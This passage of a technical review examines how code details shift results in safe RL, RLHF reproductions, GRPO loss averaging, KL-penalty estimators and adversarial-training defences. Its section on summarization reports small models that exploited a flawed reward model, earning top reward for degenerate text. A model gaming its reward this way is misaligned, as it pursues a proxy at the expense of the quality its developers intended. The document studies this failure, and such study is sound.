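| PointButton1 | 7.78 ± 1.51 | 15.56 ± 4.34 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 24.85 ± 8.39 |
| PointPush1 | 8.88 ± 3.66 | 10.68 ± 2.26 | 25.35 ± 2.37 | 20.36 ± 3.27 |
| PointGoal1 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 27.47 ± 2.13 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

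On PointButton1 and PointPush1, gradient ascent meets the limit of 10 but exceeds the limit of 25, while the PID controller exceeds 10 but meets 25. With ten seeds, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation. On PointPush1, both violations are smaller than one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. On PointButton1, the controller clearly exceeds the limit of 10, but its average at 25 is too uncertain to tell whether it meets that limit.

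The rules differ most on PointGoal1, where lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the controller's cost by only 11 percent. The controller's settings may have made it too slow to enforce the stricter limit. Spoor and colleagues set the weights on current and accumulated violation to 0.0001, which is 500 times and five times smaller, respectively, than the defaults in the FSRL library. If cost stays 17.5 above the limit, the accumulated term raises $\lambda$ by less than 0.002 per update, or by about 3 over all 1,750 updates in a run. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, so their results don't show how PID controllers perform in general.

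They also changed how OmniSafe combines reward and cost. Their update direction is

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert}$$

The factor $\beta$, which here is not the KL penalty weight, rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so the two have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$ on every task. This makes multipliers comparable between tasks, which was necessary for the study, but a multiplier from its charts would have a different effect in a program without the rescaling.

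Choosing the Lagrange multiplier with hindsight didn't guarantee safety. On Ant with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier that Spoor and colleagues selected as optimal led to an average cost of 506 (standard deviation 296). They recommend testing Lagrangian methods at several cost limits and list suitable limits for each of eight tasks. The usual limit of 25 isn't on any of these lists.

### Inherited baselines in newer papers

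Researchers who propose new methods or benchmarks rarely write their own baselines. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared a new algorithm with ten baselines from SafePO, using that library's default settings and a cost limit of 0. Their algorithm requires each update to achieve a fixed share, normally 75 percent, of the largest cost reduction possible within the KL limit, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward.

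A cost limit of 0 changes how the baselines behave, because cost can never fall below the limit and so a Lagrange multiplier can never decrease. Wagner and colleagues point out that the results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The results also depend on the update rule. If cost stays at 50 and the learning rate is 0.035, as in SafePO's example, the textbook rule raises the multiplier by 35 in 20 updates. Adam, which SafePO uses, needs about 1,000 updates for the same increase, the entire length of a run in this study.

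CPO has a different problem at this limit. Whenever no permitted step would bring cost down to zero, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues found that most of CPO's updates on CarCircle were at right angles to the direction that would increase reward, or pointed away from it, and they conclude that CPO spent much of its training in recovery. On the harder version of CarGoal, CPO ended with a reward of −0.89 and a cost of 13, while SB-TRPO had a reward of 2.1 and a cost of 18.

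Wagner and colleagues have a good reason for choosing 0. If a single violation could be a catastrophe, a limit of 25 makes little sense, and an algorithm that can't handle a limit of 0 is unsuitable. They also tested the baselines at a limit of 15. On the easier tasks the baselines became much less safe without earning much more reward, and on the harder ones they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe. The choice of limit therefore doesn't seem to explain all of SB-TRPO's advantage. But they ran SafePO's programs with default settings at a limit far from the library's usual 25, and tuning the baselines for a limit of 0 might improve their results.

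*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) applied eight algorithms from OmniSafe to industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing inventories, and kept the cost limit at 25. In Safety Gym, that limit allows 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. In SafeOR-Gym, cost is a sum of penalties for things like overfilled storage or unmet demand, and many episodes last only 24 to 31 steps. The same limit therefore sets a different safety requirement, and its strictness varies with the units of each problem.

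For the deterministic planning problems, unlike robot tasks, Ramanujam and colleagues could use conventional optimization software to calculate the highest reward possible without breaking any constraint. They could therefore compare each algorithm with the true optimum instead of with another library's PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian offered one of the best available trade-offs between reward and cost in seven environments, more than any other algorithm, while CPO did so in only one.

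Ramanujam and colleagues attribute CPO's result to its "more conservative update structure". The missing factor and apparent sign error in OmniSafe's CPO may have caused some of the behaviour they attribute to the algorithm, if the version they ran contained the same code.

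## Reproductions of language-model alignment training

OpenAI published its first code for training language models from human preferences in 2019. Researchers led by Shengyi Huang at Hugging Face, the company that maintains the TRL library, have since tried twice to reproduce OpenAI's results. Later studies looked at how GRPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens and how programs calculate its KL penalty. The main studies measured reward, answer length, accuracy or judged quality, but not whether the trained models were safer.

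### Matching OpenAI's learning curves

In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote OpenAI's 2019 program in PyTorch. They also got the original running so they could compare the two directly. This was difficult because the old code runs only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 processors. Part of OpenAI's data had also been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar text.

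They reproduced two tasks in which a model learns to continue a text in a particular style, either with positive sentiment or with vivid description. The learning curves were nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code. To get this close, they copied many small details, including these:

- Temperature: OpenAI's program divides the model's raw scores for each token by the sampling temperature before it calculates probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.
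- Response length: the program always generates a fixed number of tokens, even after the model has produced the token that marks the end of a text. Hugging Face's standard generation code stops there.
- Variance: both programs rescale rewards by their standard deviation, but PyTorch's default divides by $n-1$ and TensorFlow's by $n$. For the nine rewards in Huang's example, the variance is 0.075 in PyTorch and 0.067 in TensorFlow.

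The post itself has a sign error in its worked example. It adds $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the new and the original policy to the reward, when it should subtract this term. Adding it would reward the model for moving away from the original policy. Since the learning curves match, the mistake is presumably only in the text, but anyone implementing the method from the post could copy it.

Huang and his co-authors left out OpenAI's summarization tasks because training was slow and brittle. One run took almost four days and would have cost about $3,000 at the price they quote. The reward went up, but they struggled to reproduce the behaviour OpenAI had reported, in which the model learned to copy well-chosen passages.

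### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the optimizer that both programs use. Its running averages of the gradient ($m$) and of the squared gradient ($v$) start at zero, so Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ at update $t$, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$. A small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. With learning rate $\alpha$, the steps are

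$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon / \sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ before it corrects $v$, which makes $\varepsilon$ effectively larger early in training. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ is about 0.032, so TensorFlow's $\varepsilon$ is effectively about 32 times PyTorch's at the first update.

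Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and a parameter's gradient is also $10^{-5}$. PyTorch's first step is $10^{-5}/(2 \times 10^{-5})$, or half the learning rate. TensorFlow's is about 0.03 of the learning rate, 16 times smaller. If the gradient stays the same, the gap closes slowly:

| Update | PyTorch step, as a share of $\alpha$ | TensorFlow step, as a share of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
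| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

For a gradient of 0.01, the first steps would be 0.999 and 0.969, so the difference matters only for parameters with very small gradients.

To measure the effect, Hugging Face's team recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each optimizer. They also implemented TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch. The table shows how far the policy had moved after the first two epochs.

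| Measure | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The experiment is convincing because changing only the optimizer's formula removed nearly the whole difference (last column). The practical effect depended on model size. Both optimizers performed about equally well in the end with the small GPT-2 model, but with GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam caused larger spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run against a target of 6.

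Both formulas come from the original Adam paper, so neither library has a bug. A paper that reports "Adam with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$" does not specify which formula its program used.

### Reproducing the summarization results

About five months later, a larger team returned to summarization. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, using open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four seeds for each size. They confirmed the main pattern, that larger models write better summaries. As the judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

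The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, but this is weaker evidence of a faithful reproduction because both are much larger. Huang and colleagues reproduced a trend but not the original numbers. They also used different base models and a single learning rate for every stage of training, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately.

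Two runs with the smallest model failed even though they earned a higher total reward than the other runs. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the models had started to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model must have overscored this text by more than that.

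The PPO code was the same for every size, so the reward model is a more likely cause. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 percent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the larger ones. Judged by reward alone, these two runs would have ranked as the best.

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, and a notable one is how the code handles the end of a text. Many programmers also use the end-of-text token to pad short texts. The training code then ignores this token, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use separate tokens. They also give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that doesn't end properly, because they trained the reward model to score only complete texts. They inferred this rule from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and from the earlier 2019 code, and they only suspect that OpenAI did the same.

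The team also tested rescaling rewards by their standard deviation. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries less often, but they were shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the models trained with and without rescaling did about equally well.

Huang and colleagues also report a mismatch between OpenAI's 2020 paper and its code, which they call a typo. The paper draws the reward model's initial weights from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model, but the code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. This may not be an error. The 2023 post writes normal distributions with the standard deviation as the second number, but many authors put the variance there, and if the paper does too, its formula matches the code.

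### Length normalization in GRPO

GRPO's original formula averages the loss within each answer and then across answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that this treats long and short answers differently.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 10 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token in the short answer a weight of −0.1 and each token in the long one −0.001. The correct policy gradient would give every token −1, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The formula therefore penalizes each token of the long wrong answer 100 times less, so a model can reduce the penalty for a mistake by writing a longer answer. Among correct answers, the formula favours short ones.

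The formula also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If one of eight answers to a question scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.33. If four of eight answers to another question score 1, it is 0.5. The division therefore raises the weight of the first question by about half relative to the second. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are very easy or very hard for the model gain weight.

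*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, goes too far in claiming that questions with unevenly split answers get larger advantages than evenly split ones. When one of eight answers is correct, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, but the seven wrong ones have only −0.38 each. The average size is 0.66, compared with 1 for an evenly split question.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. Since the researchers removed both divisions at once, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

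*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the length-based explanation. In its experiments with a simpler supervised method, models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's formula could have caused part of the growth. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares training on correct and incorrect answers, still finds the same trends when it repeats its experiment without this length bias.

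Dividing by response length is part of GRPO's published formula, but in PPO it is a departure from the paper. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs for language models, in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided by response length, some since before GRPO existed, although the PPO objective as Liu and colleagues write it does not include the division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

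### Averages that depend on the hardware

Most libraries now offer several ways to average the loss. The table shows the weight of a token, before multiplying by the advantage, in a batch with a 10-token answer and a 1,000-token answer. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, here a length limit of 1,000 tokens.

| Averaging rule | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
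| All tokens in the batch | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Both newer rules give tokens in the two answers equal weight, but averaging over all tokens makes that weight depend on how many tokens the batch contains. If both answers had 10 tokens, each token's weight would be 0.05 under that rule, while it would stay at 0.0005 under Dr. GRPO.

"All tokens in the batch" is also ambiguous when several processors share the work. *Loss Types*, a documentation page for another training library, Swift, distinguishes the BNPO rule, which averages over the tokens on each processor, from DAPO, which averages over the tokens on all of them. Suppose one processor has 100 tokens and another has 900. If the program averages on each processor and then averages the two results, a token on the first processor counts nine times as much as one on the second. If a single processor handled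 the same batch, every token would count equally.

Until October 2024, a fault in gradient accumulation affected a great deal of shared training code. Programs often use gradient accumulation to save memory. They split a batch into smaller pieces, calculate the gradient for each piece and add up the results, which should give the same answer as processing the whole batch at once. In Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many other training programs use, the answer was different because the code averaged the loss within each piece first, which gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with little text.

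The size of the error depended on how unequal the pieces were, so two researchers with identical settings but different amounts of memory could have trained different models.

### One name for several algorithms

Library developers responded to the length bias by changing their defaults. In April 2025, Hugging Face's TRL documentation still listed the original average as the first definition of GRPO, followed by alternatives. A later version gives `dapo` as the default and marks `grpo`, the original formula, as "not recommended". EasyDeL, another training library, also defaults to `dapo` in its GRPO settings.

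The new labels can also be misleading. DAPO is a complete training method from a 2025 paper, but TRL's `dapo` setting changes only how the program averages the loss. Hugging Face tells users who want to reproduce the paper to add a penalty for overlong answers and set other options. The same trainer can also run Dr. GRPO and GSPO, which calculates one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. The recommended settings for GSPO include the old `grpo` average. Someone who turns on GSPO's ratio without also choosing that average gets a combination that differs from both the DAPO and GSPO papers.

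The default settings in verl don't run GRPO. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains that users have to select GRPO's advantage calculation and separately turn on the KL loss, which is off by default. It also warns that averaging the loss as the original GRPO paper does may be unstable for long reasoning.

GRPO inherited clipping from PPO, but in practice the clipping can also have no effect. According to Hugging Face's documentation, TRL makes one update per batch by default, and clipping never affects the first update on a batch. A model described as trained with GRPO may therefore have been trained with or without clipping, with or without a KL penalty, and with any of several averaging methods.

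### Three forms of the KL penalty

Even when two programs both include a KL penalty with the same weight, they may push the model in different directions. The aim is to limit $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from answers $y$ that the model has just generated. Three estimates are common. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are

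$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition. The average of $k_3$ is the same, because $\rho$ averages to 1, and $k_3$ usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of $k_2$ is only approximately right. GRPO uses $k_3$, but training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily have the right gradient.

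For any estimate $f$, the gradient of its average over the model's own answers has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f] + \mathbb{E}[f\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

The first part is the change in $f$ for fixed answers, and the second comes from the change in which answers the model generates. A program that uses $f$ as a loss calculates only the first part, while one that subtracts $f$ from the reward calculates only the second.

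For $k_1$, the first part is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which equals zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The second part is therefore the entire gradient. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward, as OpenAI's original program does, works as intended, while using $k_1$ as a loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

For $k_3$ used as a loss, the gradient of $-\log\rho$ again averages to zero, which leaves

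$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_3] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\rho\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward gives the intended gradient minus this one. The biased estimate $k_2$ has the right gradient when used as a loss, since $\nabla k_2 = k_1 \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$.

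| Estimate | Correct average | Gradient when used as a loss | Gradient when used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | yes | zero | intended |
| $k_2$ | no | intended | not the intended one |
| $k_3$ | yes | opposite direction | intended minus opposite |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove the results for losses, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives them independently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, suggest that GRPO's version may come from choosing a formula that estimates the divergence well and overlooking its role as a loss. Authors disagree about which direction to call the "reverse" KL, so comparing these papers requires checking their definitions.

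Using $k_3$ in the reward can push the trained model away from the reference model, as an example with two possible answers shows. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time, but the trained model gives A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. The penalty should make B more likely. With $k_1$, the penalty is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. A negative penalty is a bonus, so the model learns to give B more often. With $k_3$, the penalty is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both versions average 0.37, the true KL divergence, but $k_3$ trains the model to give B even less often.

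Using $k_3$ as a loss always pulls towards the reference, but with a different strength. Tang and Munos give the best policy under each direction of the KL divergence:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi^*_{\mathrm{opp}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes a strange answer 1 percent of the time, and a faulty reward model scores it 1 while scoring everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.3$, the intended penalty would hold the strange answer to 22 percent, but the $k_3$ loss would let it reach 70 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$ neither penalty is strong enough, and the numbers are 99.5 and 90 percent. So a value of $\beta$ that worked with one form of the penalty may not work with another.

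### Measured effects of the KL penalty

The difference between the $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient matters more when the model is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, where it stayed close to the reference. The two methods gave similar rewards at each level of KL divergence, because their gradient directions are almost equal when the policies are similar. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL divergence between them. These models started far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while the $k_3$ loss reduced it little.

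Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ both as a loss and in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. The results largely fit the theory:

- $k_1$ in the reward was stable and gave the best accuracy.
- $k_3$ as a loss was stable but less accurate.
- $k_1$ as a loss made training unstable at several weights, and otherwise performed about as well as no penalty.
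- $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight.

At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy with $k_1$ in the reward was on average 6 percent higher in relative terms than with the $k_3$ loss on mathematics tests, and 19 percent higher on university science questions. Llama's relative improvement was larger in mathematics (16 percent) than in science (4 percent), so the results don't show that the correct gradient particularly helps on unfamiliar subjects.

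Another test supports the gradient explanation. Shah and colleagues put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. Training no longer collapsed, and this version outperformed using $k_3$ in the loss alone. However, they couldn't explain why the correct gradient improves accuracy. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy, and in a separate experiment on predicting the behaviour of computer code, training without any penalty worked best. For these tasks, the form of the penalty may matter less than whether to use one.

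The stability of the $k_3$ loss may not carry over to other models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its training curves show severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient with $k_3$ but not with $k_2$, probably because the method compares the probabilities of whole answers. If each of 200 tokens is 5 percent more likely under the reference, $\rho$ is 1.05 for each token but about 17,000 for the answer.

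Treating each token separately avoids such numbers but introduces another error. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore their KL divergence. Tang and Munos showed that a loss calculated token by token leaves out this effect, even with $k_2$. In their imitation experiment, including the effect reduced the divergence faster.

Researchers disagree about whether the $k_3$ loss is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug because the programs penalize the opposite direction of the divergence from the one stated in the papers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies $k_3$ with a version of the KL divergence for quantities that needn't add up to 1, and treats it as a design choice. Under either view, using the $k_3$ loss is drift if the paper states the usual KL objective.

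Libraries make the choice hard to see. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and the option names differ in each library. verl also has an option called `k3+`, which, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reports the value of $k_3$ but trains with the gradient of $k_2$. Two runs could therefore log the same KL estimate for the same answers while updating the model in different directions.

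### When the samples are not fresh

All of these derivations assume that the answers come from the exact policy being updated. This is often untrue, because many systems keep generating answers with an older copy of the model while training continues, and most use separate programs for generating and training, whose probabilities differ slightly. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens the differences add up to about 0.3, so their probabilities for the whole answer would typically differ by around 30 percent.

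This also distorts the KL estimate. If the answers come from another policy $\mu$, the average of $k_1$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which can be negative, although a real KL divergence can't. A negative value in a training log is therefore a useful warning that the samples may not match the policy. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the gradient of $k_2$ becomes biased as well, though generally less than the others. GRPO corrects the reward part of its objective for the age of the samples but not the KL part, a mismatch that *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies and repairs.

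Shah and colleagues tested the effect of old samples by training on answers from copies of the model that were up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. On a number puzzle, training became unstable without a KL penalty but stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. TRL's current default of no KL penalty may therefore be a good choice with fresh samples but a bad one with old samples.

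### Removing the penalty outside mathematics

The argument for dropping the KL penalty comes mostly from reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the penalty helps keep the language model's outputs within that range. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and this check stays valid however much the language model changes. They therefore set $\beta$ to zero.

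This reasoning doesn't apply to training for harmlessness or helpfulness with a learned reward model, but a developer can use the same GRPO trainer for it, and the penalty still defaults to zero. The experiments on penalty forms don't show how risky this is, because Tang and Munos, and Shah's group, trained on tasks with checkable answers or on imitation. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' work on summaries, where two of the smallest models learned to exploit the reward model even with a penalty of 0.05. With the penalty at zero, nothing in their objective would have penalized moving so far from the original model.

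## Defences re-tested under changed training and evaluation settings

A defence is a method for keeping a model accurate or harmless when someone tries to make it fail. Researchers who re-test defences often find them weaker than the original papers reported. Two common reasons are that the code trained the model differently from the way the paper describes, and that the original evaluation was too narrow to reveal the model's weaknesses.

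When a re-tested defence gives a different result, researchers can check whether training or evaluation is the likely cause by changing one at a time. They can first run the new test on the original saved model, where any change in the result points to the evaluation. They can then retrain the model and keep the original test to look for differences caused by the training code or its settings. Differences in evaluation code may also change the scores, even when two programs supposedly run the same test.

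### Early stopping in adversarial training

The longest record of such re-tests concerns image classifiers. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on the worst changes an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

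Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\ell$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so most programs use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then brings the total change back within the limit. Robust error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

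TRADES, a 2019 method, uses a different objective that balances ordinary error against robust error. Its reported robust error of 43.4 percent looked like a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a classifier's robust error throughout plain adversarial training. The error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training. Saving the model when its robust error was lowest was therefore enough to match TRADES.

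The public TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and stops at epoch 76, which is about the right moment. When Rice and colleagues trained past that point, robust error rose from 44.1 percent at best to 50.6 percent, nearly as bad as plain adversarial training. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from the schedule in its code rather than its new objective.

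The attack program also affected the comparison. With the program from the TRADES study, plain training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3 percent, against the reported 43.4 percent for TRADES. Rice's PGD program was slightly stronger and raised the errors to 43.2 percent for plain training and 45.0 percent for TRADES. The paper's headline comparison of 43.2 with 43.4 seems to mix the two attack programs, and it understates the lead of plain training.

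Rice and colleagues had used the test set to choose when to stop training, which can make a result look better than it is. To check this, they repeated the choice using 1,000 images held out from the training set. With a smaller network, the robust error was 46.9 percent when the held-out images determined the stopping point and 46.7 percent when the test set did, so using the test set made little difference. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only extra unlabelled data, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

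### Weight decay and the return of TRADES

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because plain training still did slightly better in the final comparison, where both methods used early stopping. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked for other differences in the code. One was weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero at every update. TRADES set it to 0.0002 and Rice's group set it to 0.0005.

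Training settings often differed between defences. Of the 21 adversarial training methods that Pang and colleagues tabulate, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and only TRADES and Rice's version of plain adversarial training used early stopping.

Pang's group then trained both methods under matched settings. The table gives their accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD alone.

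| Weight decay | Plain: ordinary images | Plain: under attack | TRADES: ordinary images | TRADES: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 | | |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 84.50 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 84.04 | 53.83 |

TRADES beats plain training by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 matters more than the choice of method, adding 3.5 points to plain training and 2.9 to TRADES. Plain training at 0.0005 therefore beats TRADES at 0.0002, which is roughly the comparison that Rice and colleagues made. They were right about early stopping, but their results understated the benefit of the TRADES objective.

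Between the lowest and highest weight decay, plain training's accuracy on ordinary images changes by less than 0.3 points, while its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack changes by more than 7, so a programmer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the effect. The size of the effect varies. On two faster versions of adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 and 1.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

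Weight decay is a tuning choice, so using a different value isn't drift. The early stop in the TRADES code is closer to a code-level optimization, because people credited its effect to the objective. In both cases the cause is how the programs trained the models, and a better attack would not have revealed it.

Another experiment by Pang and colleagues shows the opposite problem, a weakness that only a better attack, AutoAttack, reveals. Some methods end the PGD attack early when they create training images. With one such schedule, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.5 to 86.6 percent, and accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 53.6 to 53.2 percent. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 48.5 to 46.0 percent.

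### RobustBench and common re-evaluation

An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. Weak attacks therefore make defences look more robust than they are. To address this, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard whose maintainers independently run AutoAttack on submitted models.

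AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first three use the model's gradients, while the last, Square Attack, needs only its outputs. An attacker with access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so if Square Attack finds many more errors, the gradient attacks have probably failed for some technical reason.

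One published defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 percent, with Square Attack accounting for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4 percent, so the standard AutoAttack evaluation had also overestimated the defence's robustness. The maintainers have since added an automatic warning for any model on which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

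By October 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations, and some research groups had begun to run AutoAttack and another attack before publishing. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models, the original evaluations and the maintainers' results differed by less than 0.1 points. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a later, stronger attack can correct an entry.

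RobustBench's reliability depends on restricting which models it accepts. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimization problem for each image, because no standard attack tests them reliably. Developers must normally share the saved model, and the maintainers mark results without one as unverified.

Testing saved models corrects for weak evaluations but not for differences in training. A method trained with a poor weight decay ranks low even if its objective is good. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a higher weight decay, it overtook the previous best models on AutoAttack's list.

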